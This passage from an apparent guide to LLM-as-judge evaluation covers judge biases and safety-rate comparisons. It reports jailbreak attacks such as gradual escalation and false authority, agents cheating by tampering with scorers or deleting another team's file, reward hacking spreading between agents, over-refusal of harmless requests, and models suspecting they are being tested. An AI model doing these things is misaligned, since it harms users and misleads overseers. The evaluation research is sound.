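A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the difference to chance agreement of about one third. But if chance agreement were one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Most of the difference probably comes from ties, which the percentages leave out and the kappas seem to include. When Soumik counted ties, the best setup had 71% agreement and a kappa of 0.55. Judges therefore seem good at picking the answer that people clearly prefer, but much worse at recognising when people have no preference, which is a serious weakness when comparing two similar models.

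A judge may also need to recognise which answer is correct, not just predict which one people will like. Norman and colleagues tested the same judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers labelled for objective correctness. The table shows results for eight of the 21 judges. The last column shows position bias, which is a preference for an answer because of where it appears.

| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Position bias |
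|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.083 |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.045 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.125 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.020 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.192 |

Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth as a judge on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. Its MT-Bench rank meant little, because the judges in fifth to seventeenth place were within 0.035 of each other. On JudgeBench, Llama reached a kappa of 0.283 and MiniMax M2.7, which was seventeenth on MT-Bench, reached 0.715, a gap much too large to be chance. An evaluator who chose Llama for its MT-Bench rank would have a poor judge of whether answers are correct.

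These figures may understate how well some of the judges can perform, because Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to keep conditions comparable.

### Position bias and consistent errors

To test for position bias, an evaluator shows the judge every pair in both orders. Each answer then appears first once, so an unbiased judge should choose the first answer half the time. Norman and colleagues define position bias as

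$$|P(\text{first answer wins})-0.5|.$$

Position bias on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. With a bias of 0.192, one of the two positions wins 69% of the time. If an evaluator always put model A in that position, A would appear to beat an equally good model at that rate.

The flip rate is the share of answer pairs on which the judge's verdict changes when the order of the answers is swapped. A judge can have no position bias on average and still have a high flip rate if it sometimes favours the first answer and sometimes the second. Flips are also more common on harder tasks. Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate was 8% on MT-Bench and 25% on the harder JudgeBench.

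Soumik tested for position bias by giving five judges two identical answers, and found a bias of at most 0.04 in each. One of those judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a bias of 0.125 in the other study. The two results are compatible, because identical answers are easy to score as a tie. Position matters more when the answers differ but neither is clearly better, as often happens with closely matched models.

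Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order won't detect position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would have a perfect test–retest reliability of 1. Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias of the 21 judges, yet its test–retest reliability was 0.992.

The same problem can affect single marks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small local models each mark 300 GPT-2 answers three times. Llama-3-8B gave the same mark all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. But their marks correlated only weakly with the average marks of nine people (0.275 and 0.340), and Llama's were 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. These are weak judges marking a very weak model, so the correlations don't carry over to stronger judges. But the results do show that evaluators need to check a judge against people even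 when its marks are repeatable.

### Length and style

Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of quality. Longer answers are often more thorough, so a test for this bias has to vary the length while keeping the content fixed. Soumik used 50 pairs in which a model expanded an answer to almost three times its length without adding facts. The test for style bias paired an answer in plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple code for headings, bold text and bullet points.

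The table gives the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other one, so an unbiased judge would score zero.

| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the length figures have standard errors of up to 0.14. The bias of Llama and Gemini Pro is therefore clear, but Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers could be due to chance. Preferring the longer answer was also sometimes justified. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

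Norman and colleagues reach a different conclusion about length. They correlated the difference in length between two MT-Bench answers with the judge's verdict, and the correlation was at most 0.0103 for any of the 21 judges. For Llama 3.3 70B it was 0.0011, even though the same model strongly preferred padded answers in Soumik's test. Real answers differ in quality as well as length, and an unbiased judge should often prefer the longer one because it is more complete. Correlations this close to zero for every judge may reflect a problem with the measure. Soumik's controlled pairs are better evidence, despite their small number, and they suggest that length bias now depends on the judge.

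Style bias was larger than length bias for every judge except Llama. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is tiny, but the judges' higher rates are hard to explain by readability alone.

*Style Outweighs Substance*, a 2024 study by Feuer and colleagues, found that judges' preferences did not correlate with separate measures of factual knowledge, safety and instruction following, and that judges gave style more weight than factual accuracy. Newer judges score much higher on JudgeBench than the ones in that study. But on JudgeBench, judges are told to pick the correct answer, so a high score doesn't show that a judge will put accuracy first when simply asked which answer is better.

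### When the judge determines the winner

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the MT-Bench questions and then used the same five models as judges. Each column of the table gives one judge's average marks.

| Model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
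| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

The top-scoring model depended on the judge. Llama scored Claude highest, GPT-5.2 scored itself highest, and the other three judges scored Gemini highest, although Qwen gave itself the same score as Gemini. Llama scored Claude only 0.08 points above Gemini, which is within the noise, but the 0.47-point lead GPT-5.2 gave itself is larger than the noise.

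That lead looks like self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. Comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with other judges' scores tests for this. The other four judges put Gemini ahead of GPT-5.2 by an average of 0.16 points, so GPT-5.2 scored itself about 0.63 points higher relative to Gemini than they did. This comparison can't prove bias, because GPT-5.2's scores might reflect a real strength that the other judges missed. Human verdicts on the same answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

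Judges agreed much more when the models were far apart in quality. Every judge except Qwen put Llama fourth and Qwen last. Judges also agreed more on MindEval, which simulates mental-health conversations. Four of the five ranked the models in the same order: Claude, GPT-5.2, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. Zhu and colleagues suggest that MindEval's specific marking criteria leave less room for judges' own preferences.

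Even on MindEval, the size of the gaps depended on the judge. Claude led GPT-5.2 by 0.16 points on the five-point scale with Llama as judge, 0.29 with GPT-5.2 and 1.45 with Claude itself. The shared ranking is good evidence that Claude was best by MindEval's criteria, but one judge's scores don't reliably show how much better it was.

### How much of the variation comes from the judge

Zhu and colleagues split each mark into five parts:

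$$X_{ij\ell}=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_{ij}+\gamma_\ell+\varepsilon_{ij\ell}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average mark that the full panel of judges would give the model, $\alpha_i$ is the effect of question $i$, and $\beta_{ij}$ is the effect of the particular answer $j$. The judge's offset $\gamma_\ell$ is how far judge $\ell$ is above or below the panel on average, and $\varepsilon_{ij\ell}$ is everything left over. With $n$ questions, $m$ answers per question and $K$ judges drawn from a panel of $T$, the variance of the model's score is

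$$\frac{V_\alpha}{n}+\frac{V_\beta}{nm}+\frac{V_\varepsilon}{nmK}+\frac{V_\gamma\,(T-K)}{K\,(T-1)},$$

where each $V$ is the variance of the effect in its subscript. More questions reduce the first three terms, but only more judges reduce the last one. For GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, with one answer per question and one judge, the four terms are 0.008, 0.001, 0.007 and 0.339. The choice of judge therefore accounts for about 96% of the variance.

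That figure is too high for a comparison, because it describes a single model's score. Much of the effect of a judge's strictness cancels out when the same judge scores both models. In the MT-Bench table, the standard deviation between judges is 0.58 points for GPT-5.2's score but only 0.25 for the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.2. Still, 0.25 is far larger than the average gap of 0.03, so the choice of judge can easily change which of the two comes first.

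Having every judge mark every answer removes the last term but multiplies the number of judge calls. CyclicJudge instead shuffles the questions and assigns the answers to each judge in turn. With 80 questions and five judges, each judge marks 16 answers per model. Every judge's average offset then counts equally, and each answer is marked only once, as it would be with a single judge.

The researchers compared this with other ways of spending five judge calls per question on MT-Bench. They counted how often the top model differed from the one the full panel ranked first.

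| How the judges are assigned | Different top model |
|---|---|
| one judge marks everything | 51% |
| a random judge marks each answer | 33% |
| all five judges mark one answer per question | 27% |
| the judges rotate over five answers per question | 20% |

With 50 calls per question, rotation's rate of disagreement with the panel fell to 0.2%, while a single judge still disagreed with the panel about half the time. On MindEval, a single judge picked a different winner in 20% of trials, and the other three methods never did.

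These rates measure how well each method reproduces the panel's verdict, which may be wrong. The panel's average reflects any preferences its members share and includes the marks contestants gave themselves. Leaving out GPT-5.2's marks would raise Gemini's average lead over GPT-5.2 from 0.03 to 0.16.

### Length-controlled win rates

In 2024 Dubois and colleagues added a correction for length to AlpacaEval. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

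$$P(m\text{ beats }b)=\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The first term, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, is the difference in quality between model $m$ and baseline $b$. The second depends on the difference between the answers' lengths, $\ell_m-\ell_b$, divided by its standard deviation $s$. The third lets the models' relative performance vary with $\gamma_x$, the difficulty of request $x$. To get the length-controlled win rate, the evaluator sets the second term to zero and averages the resulting probabilities over all requests.

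Suppose a model's answers are all one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the quality term is −0.2, $\phi$ is 0.8 and difficulty has no effect. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61, so the ordinary win rate is $\sigma(0.41)$, or 60%. Without the length term, the win rate is $\sigma(-0.2)$, or 45%, so the model appears to beat the baseline only because its answers are longer.

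The correction can be large on real answers. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers in different styles and compared them with its ordinary answers.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Win rate | Length-controlled | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| be concise | 16.0 | 35.2 | 10.8 |
| be detailed | 65.8 | 54.1 | 61.6 |
| be detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2 | 49.4 | 66.7 |

Length control narrowed the gap between concise and detailed answers from 50 points to 19, but the gap was 51 points when people judged the answers. Hu and colleagues conclude that the correction is unreliable because it also removes credit for information that readers want. Dubois and colleagues, however, found that it raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. These findings concern different comparisons, so length control may improve a ranking of many different models but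 understate the benefit of a change that makes one model's answers both longer and more useful. Reporting win rates with and without length control, along with average answer lengths, shows readers how much the results depend on the correction.

Hu and colleagues prefer to compare each answer with a reference of similar length. In 2024 they used this method to measure how much DPO improved Tülu 2, an older family of open models. DPO lengthened the 70-billion-parameter model's average answer from 184 to 267 words. It raised that model's win rate by 8.3 points in the ordinary comparison and by 7.0 with length-matched references. The 7-billion-parameter model's win rate rose by 4.7 and 3.2 points respectively. By this measure, longer answers account for about a sixth of the larger model's gain and a third of the smaller one's. These shares are rough, because the length-matched references were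 also easier to beat.

### When the judge also labelled the training data

Developers often get the labels for preference optimisation from a language model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of Tülu 3 had GPT-4o score answers to 271,000 prompts. If a related GPT-4 model then judges the trained model on AlpacaEval 2, the trained model scores higher for matching preferences it learned from GPT-4o's labels.

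Training can also greatly exaggerate a small preference in the labels. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three bold headings and the other had two. The model's average rose from 5.9 bold headings per answer to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. The dataset was deliberately artificial, but the result shows how a labeller's mild preference for formatting could become much stronger in the trained model.

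*Preference Leakage* (2025), by Li and colleagues, found that judges favoured models trained on data from a related model. The judge and the model that generated the data counted as related if they were the same model, if one was trained from the other, or if they belonged to the same family. The effect was much stronger after supervised fine-tuning on the related model's answers than after DPO.

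Using a related labeller doesn't always raise the final score. Geng and colleagues labelled the same answer pairs twice, once with GPT-4o choosing the better answer and once with a rule that always preferred the answer from the larger of two small models. The labels agreed on 80.5% of the pairs, and the models trained on them had similar averages over 11 benchmarks (62.9 with GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 with the rule's).

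The exception was AlpacaEval 2, where the model trained on GPT-4o's labels did worse. Its answers were about 200 characters longer, and Geng and colleagues think the benchmark's length correction penalised them. If so, the model lost points for a preference for longer answers that it had learned from GPT-4o's labels.

The loop matters less when two methods train on the same labels, because both can benefit from it. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, compared their new method with DPO on the same data, much of which GPT-4 had scored. Their judges were GPT-4o-mini, which is related to the labeller, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which comes from another company. This is better than using one related judge, but the main results give only the average of the two judges' win rates, so readers can't check whether the same method won under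 both. One method might also fit GPT-4's scoring more closely than the other, even on identical data.

An evaluator can test whether judges favour models trained on their own family's labels by using a judge from each labeller's family and one from neither. Suppose GPT labelled model A's training data and Claude labelled model B's. If a GPT judge prefers A in 58% of comparisons and a Claude judge prefers A in 46%, each may have this bias. The unrelated judge can help settle the disagreement, although it may share some of the other judges' preferences.

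An unrelated judge offers less protection when a model has learned to exploit a weakness that many judges share. The Llama model that learned to win on Arena-Hard by refusing requests was trained against a different judge from the one that scored it. Judges can even reward answers that ignore the request. In 2024 Zheng and colleagues achieved an 86.5% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by submitting the same fixed text for every request. Researchers should therefore read some of the winning answers themselves before reporting a large gain in win rate.

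### What each remedy fixes

Soumik compared several ways of instructing a judge. The table shows results averaged over the five judges. For MT-Bench, these are how often the judges agreed with people, counting ties. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

| Method | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| simple instruction | 63.5 | 75.5 |
| both orders, with a tie if the verdicts differ | 65.6 | 69.4 |
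| rubric with five criteria | 64.5 | 74.1 |
| step-by-step reasoning before the verdict | 65.7 | 80.1 |
| all three together | 68.2 | 70.9 |

Judging each pair in both orders appears to lower accuracy on LLMBar, largely because every pair there has a better answer and a tie counts as an error. In a comparison of two models, a tie gives each model half a win, so pairs on which the judge follows position alone favour neither model. Judging in both orders is therefore worth the extra judgements when estimating a win rate, even though it can make individual verdicts less accurate. It does not correct for biases related to length, style or self-preference.

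A rubric lists the criteria the judge should apply. Soumik's general rubric, which covered qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clarity, made little difference on average and lowered Llama's agreement on LLMBar by 8 points. The consistent rankings on MindEval suggest that a task-specific rubric may work better, but MindEval also differs from MT-Bench in other ways.

Asking the judge for its reasoning first helped most on LLMBar, mainly because Claude's agreement rose from 74% to 87%. It also reduced style bias, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Those biases are still large, so evaluators who don't want formatting to count should convert both models' answers to the same plain format before judging them. None of the methods reduced length bias in every judge.

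A panel of judges from several model families reduces the influence of any one judge's biases, including its preference for its own answers. It can't remove a bias that most of the judges share. The five judges in Soumik's study had an average markdown bias of +0.53, so averaging their verdicts would still strongly favour formatted answers. Where possible, the panel should exclude the models under test, related models and the models that labelled their training data. Publishing each judge's results separately shows whether a model's lead depends on one judge.

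Some evaluators keep the lower of two judges' scores instead of the average. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, so that a judge's own answers could score high only if the other judge also scored them high. Two people then rated a sample without knowing which model had written each answer. The judges' scores agreed well with theirs, with kappas of 0.76 and 0.80 on two tasks. These judges had reference answers to compare against, which makes judging easier than it is for open-ended requests.

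Only human labels can correct a bias that all the judges share. The evaluator has people judge a random sample of the same pairs, then shifts the judge's win rate by the average difference between their verdicts and the judge's:

$$\text{corrected win rate}=\overline{J}_{\text{all}}+\overline{(H-J)}_{\text{sample}},$$

where $J$ is the judge's verdict and $H$ the human one, each 1 if model A wins and 0 if B wins. Suppose the judge gives A a win rate of 58% on 800 prompts. On a random 200 of them, the judge's figure is 57% and the human one is 50%. The corrected win rate is then 51%.

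This correction adds noise. If the people and the judge disagree on a quarter of the sample, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 43% to 59%. The judge's 8-point margin over an even split is no longer evidence that A is better. A sample of 200 would be enough to detect a very large bias but not to show which of two similar models is better.

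Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025) that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. A judge therefore helps least in testing the strongest models, because no better model is available to judge them.

The human labels used to check a judge have to cover answers from the models under comparison, since a judge that agrees with people about older models may still favour a new model's style. The people labelling the answers should not know which model wrote them, and should judge them by the standard that the claim concerns. If the claim is about accuracy, they need the time and expertise to check facts, because quick human votes can also reward length and formatting.

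## Comparing how safely two models behave

A safety score is usually a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that a model helps with. No program can check this the way it checks a maths answer, so a judge, usually another language model, decides what counts as harmful. Changing only the judge can more than halve the rate.

### What evaluators measure

The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. Evaluators usually call it the attack success rate when they jailbreak the model by disguising the requests or pressing it over several turns. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. For agents, evaluators count the runs in which the agent misbehaves, for example by cheating on its task or attacking a system it had no permission to access.

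A low compliance rate alone doesn't show that a model behaves well. A model that refused everything would score zero, and a model can also score low because it doesn't understand the requests. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-2-7B, a base model from 2023, gave harmful answers to 78% of plain requests but to only 0.7% of requests in ciphers and other encodings. A base model has had no safety training, so it probably couldn't decode the encoded requests.

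A model can also score well on tests for one kind of misconduct and badly on tests for another. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this model made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one security company's tests, the later GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate of 20 models. The releases and tests differ, so the results don't conflict, but neither supports a general claim that a model is "safer".

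The choice of attack can reverse a ranking. In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to get six models to help with 200 harmful goals. The table shows how often two of them complied fully.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| plain request | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| gradual escalation from harmless questions | 20% | 50% |
| false authority and urgency from the start | 72% | 31% |

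The attack success rate also depends on the number of attempts allowed. On Gray Swan's chemical-weapons test, a single attempt gets past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and those of Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time. If every attempt on Astra had the same independent chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability $1-0.986^{10}$, or 13%. Comparing that figure with Neon's single-attempt rate would wrongly make Astra look less safe. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) found that organisations use different attacks, attempt limits and judges, which makes their safety results hard to compare. Pape and colleagues found that the inference engine can also change the attack success rate.

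### When a new judge looks like a safety gain

Before choosing a judge, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 label the same 190 responses with the same instructions. The possible labels were full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no usable response. The two judges gave the same label to 83.7% of the responses, but GPT-4o labeled 12.1% as full compliance and GPT-5.2 labeled 4.7% that way.

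GPT-4o labeled 23 responses fully compliant, and GPT-5.2 labeled 9. In all 14 disagreements about full compliance, GPT-5.2 gave a lower label to a response that GPT-4o called compliant. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, all 14 would go the same way about once in 8,000 times, so the judges do apply different standards for full compliance.

Suppose a developer used GPT-4o to judge last year's checkpoint and GPT-5.2 to judge this year's. Even if both checkpoints gave these 190 responses, the developer could report that harmful compliance had fallen by 61%. To prevent this, the developer can save the old checkpoint's responses and have the new judge label them as well.

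Using one judge for both models removes this error, but which model looks safer can still depend on whether partial compliance counts as a failure. Under the gradual-escalation attack, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash complied fully with about the same share of the goals (28% and 27%). When Wang and colleagues also counted partial compliance, the rates were 73% and 83%, so GPT-4o looked clearly safer. Many papers use this broader count or something like it. Hu, Datla and colleagues, for example, treat a response as a failure if it contains any harmful content.

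Comparison with human labels doesn't show exactly which responses should count as fully compliant. Human annotators agreed with only 58% of GPT-5.2's labels of full compliance, so even GPT-5.2, the stricter of the two judges, seems to overcount. But when two people labelled the same 50 responses, their agreement on full compliance had a kappa of only 0.56.

The definition matters less when the responses are clear-cut. WildGuard, a small model trained to classify harmful text, agreed with GPT-5.2 about full compliance on 98.3% of 1,175 responses to plain requests. Of 290 responses from multi-turn attacks, WildGuard flagged 59% as harmful, while GPT-5.2 rated 35% fully compliant and another 34% partly compliant. Changing the judge is therefore riskiest in tests that use strong attacks, which produce more borderline answers.

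### Judges agree about violence but not about advice

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges on GPT-4o mini's answers to two sets of requests. One set had 300 requests for regulated advice or automated decisions, on subjects such as credit scores and hiring, and the other had 56 requests about violence, self-harm and crime. The judges gave each answer yes-or-no verdicts on several criteria. The table shows their agreement on the English answers, with Krippendorff's alpha, a counterpart of kappa for any number of judges, in brackets.

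| Question to the judge | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | 74% (−0.04) | 92% (0.60) |
| Did the model refuse? | 99.8% (0.40) | 95% (0.90) |
| Did it give a warning? | 82% (0.13) | 81% (0.52) |

The 74% agreement is weak evidence that the judges applied the same standard, because most of them called nearly every piece of advice safe and would often agree by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of it unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. An invented case shows how this split produces the numbers above. If five judges called every answer safe and a sixth called 80% of them unsafe, pairs of judges would agree 73% of the time on average, and alpha would be below zero.

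Alpha can also understate agreement when one verdict dominates. In the advice category, the judges almost never disagreed about refusals, yet alpha was only 0.40 because there were hardly any refusals. This effect can't explain the safety result, where the judges disagreed roughly a quarter of the time. Choosing Haiku instead of one of the other judges would make a model that looks safe at giving financial advice look unsafe. The study has no human labels, so it doesn't show whether Haiku or the other judges were right.

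Judges sometimes changed their verdicts when only the language changed. Haiku's safety verdicts on the advice agreed across six languages 80% of the time. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash called a response safe in English but unsafe in Hindi because the Hindi version lacked warnings, though the English version lacked them too.

### Judges that keep their own definition of harm

One possible remedy is to write the definition of harm into the judge's instructions. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* with 13 judges, three of them built for safety. The judges classified requests as safe or unsafe under different written policies. Under one policy, any mention of self-harm was safe and any sexual content was unsafe. Under another, every mention of a sensitive subject was unsafe, even a neutral question about where to find help.

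On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, these policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. Removing the standard policy made almost no difference to the judges' accuracy. They seem to have applied a definition learned in training, which the standard policy happened to match.

The judges could follow unfamiliar rules that didn't conflict with that training. Most succeeded when a policy declared only ball sports unsafe, although the Claude models and a few others still flagged some truly harmful requests that this policy allowed. When the researchers kept the two modified policies but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the labels 1 and 2 and removed any mention of safety, the judges adapted more than twice as well. The judges had therefore understood the policies well enough to follow them more closely under the original wording.

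Two laboratories with different safety policies may therefore be measuring much the same thing if they use the same judge, and two with the same policy may be measuring different things if their judges differ. High agreement with people on a standard test doesn't show that a judge will follow a new policy, because in this study the more accurate judges were not consistently better at doing so. Evaluators can check this directly by giving the judge a few dozen cases where the policy calls for a different verdict from common practice and seeing whether its verdicts change. If they don't, neutral labels are worth trying.

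### Rewording the same request

Most safety benchmarks word each harmful request in only one way. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 370 harmful requests, each in five wordings. These were the original, a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Every model received the same text. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer, and the last column counts a request if any of its five wordings got one.

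| Model | Original | Chinese | Indirect question | Any wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 7.8 | 7.3 | 27.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 6.8 | 25.1 |

GPT-4o mini looks much safer than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the original requests and less safe in Chinese, and both gaps are more than two standard errors. DeepSeek-V3 goes from last place on the original wording to second on the indirect questions. Some of the indirect questions were milder than the originals, and only 82% kept the harmful intent, according to the judge. But that applies equally to every model, so it doesn't explain why DeepSeek improved most.

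No rewording consistently got the most harmful answers. Only six of the 20 comparisons with the original wording were significant, and most of those showed fewer harmful answers with the rewording. The last column is much higher than the others because different wordings got harmful answers to different requests. The two Gemini models look equally safe on the original wording, but Pro is 7 points worse when a harmful answer to any wording counts.

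Repeating the original prompts wouldn't have revealed this. When Zhou and colleagues ran them five times at temperature zero on GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, none of the 370 requests that had been safe became unsafe. A rate that counts a request as unsafe if any wording of it gets an unsafe answer is comparable only when both models face the same wordings, because each extra wording can raise the rate but not lower it, and gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless answer by mistake.

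The same rewordings also changed some responses to 250 harmless requests. Each model answered between 6% and 18% of these in the original wording but refused them in another, and DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate. The models' decisions therefore seem unstable in both directions, and a comparison that rewords only harmful requests would miss the refusals of harmless ones.

### A judge that passed its checks

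The judge in the rewording study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from a company whose models the study didn't test. It was given the original harmful request and judged whether the response gave practically useful help with it. A person labelled 185 of the responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreement between the two on harmful answers had a kappa of 0.86. Kappa was 0.92 for English responses and just over 0.8 for Chinese and mixed ones, so errors by the judge in reading non-English text probably don't explain the differences between wordings.

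GPT-4o then judged 250 of the responses and agreed with the first judge on 95.2% of them. One judge called 21 responses harmful and the other 19. At those rates, the two would agree on 85.3% by chance, so kappa was 0.67.

The counts imply that both judges flagged the same 14 responses, while one judge alone flagged another 7 and the other alone flagged another 5. These 12 disagreements nearly cancel, so the two judges give almost the same overall rate. In MUSE, 14 disagreements about full compliance all went one way, and the rate more than doubled. When comparing rates, the direction of the disagreements is therefore more informative than their number, and evaluators should report that direction for each model separately.

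These checks are good evidence that a language model can judge safety reliably when the question is concrete and the requests are direct. They don't show that it would judge as reliably on subtler material, such as financial advice or long attacks. The human check also used one annotator and deliberately included many harmful responses, which tends to make kappa higher than it would be on a typical sample.

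### Cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker

Agent tests have a different weakness, because they often run a few scenarios many times. The cheating test in Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, has 25 scenarios. A model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The scores were 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon.

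What counts as cheating again depends on the definition. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free disk space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, but not how many variants each scenario has. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs, and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Fable's 4.1% and another OpenAI model's 1.1% are not multiples of 0.8%, so some scenarios probably have several variants.

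Runs of one scenario are not independent, because they share whatever makes cheating easy or tempting, and those conditions can greatly change how often models cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with six leading models in which 33% of agents cheated when they had no record of teammates' work to look at, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's successful cheat.

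Neon could score 8.0% in two ways. It might have an 8% chance of cheating in every run, or it might always cheat in two scenarios and never in the other 23. In the second case, rerunning the same scenarios would give 8.0% every time, but a new set of 25 might include no scenarios in which Neon cheats, or five. The table gives rough z-scores for both extremes, treating the two models' results as independent.

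| Comparison | Gap in points | 125 independent runs | All-or-nothing scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra and Fable | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Fable and Neon | 3.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Astra and Neon | 7.2 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | 62.0 | 14 | 6 |

Using more than 125 runs would raise the figures in the third column but not in the last one. The truth probably lies between the two extremes, so clustering could cast doubt on any of the gaps between Astra, Fable and Neon, but not on the conclusion that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more than Astra.

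This extra uncertainty applies only to claims about situations beyond these 25 scenarios. To support such a claim, an evaluator can compare the models scenario by scenario and calculate the error by resampling whole scenarios with all their runs. Publishing the cheating rate for each scenario would let readers see whether a lead comes from many scenarios or just one or two.

### Models that recognise a test

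Testing more scenarios won't help if a model behaves differently because it suspects a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

Let $r$ be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, $h_s$ its misconduct rate in those runs and $h_n$ its rate in the others. The measured rate is

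$$r\,h_s+(1-r)\,h_n.$$

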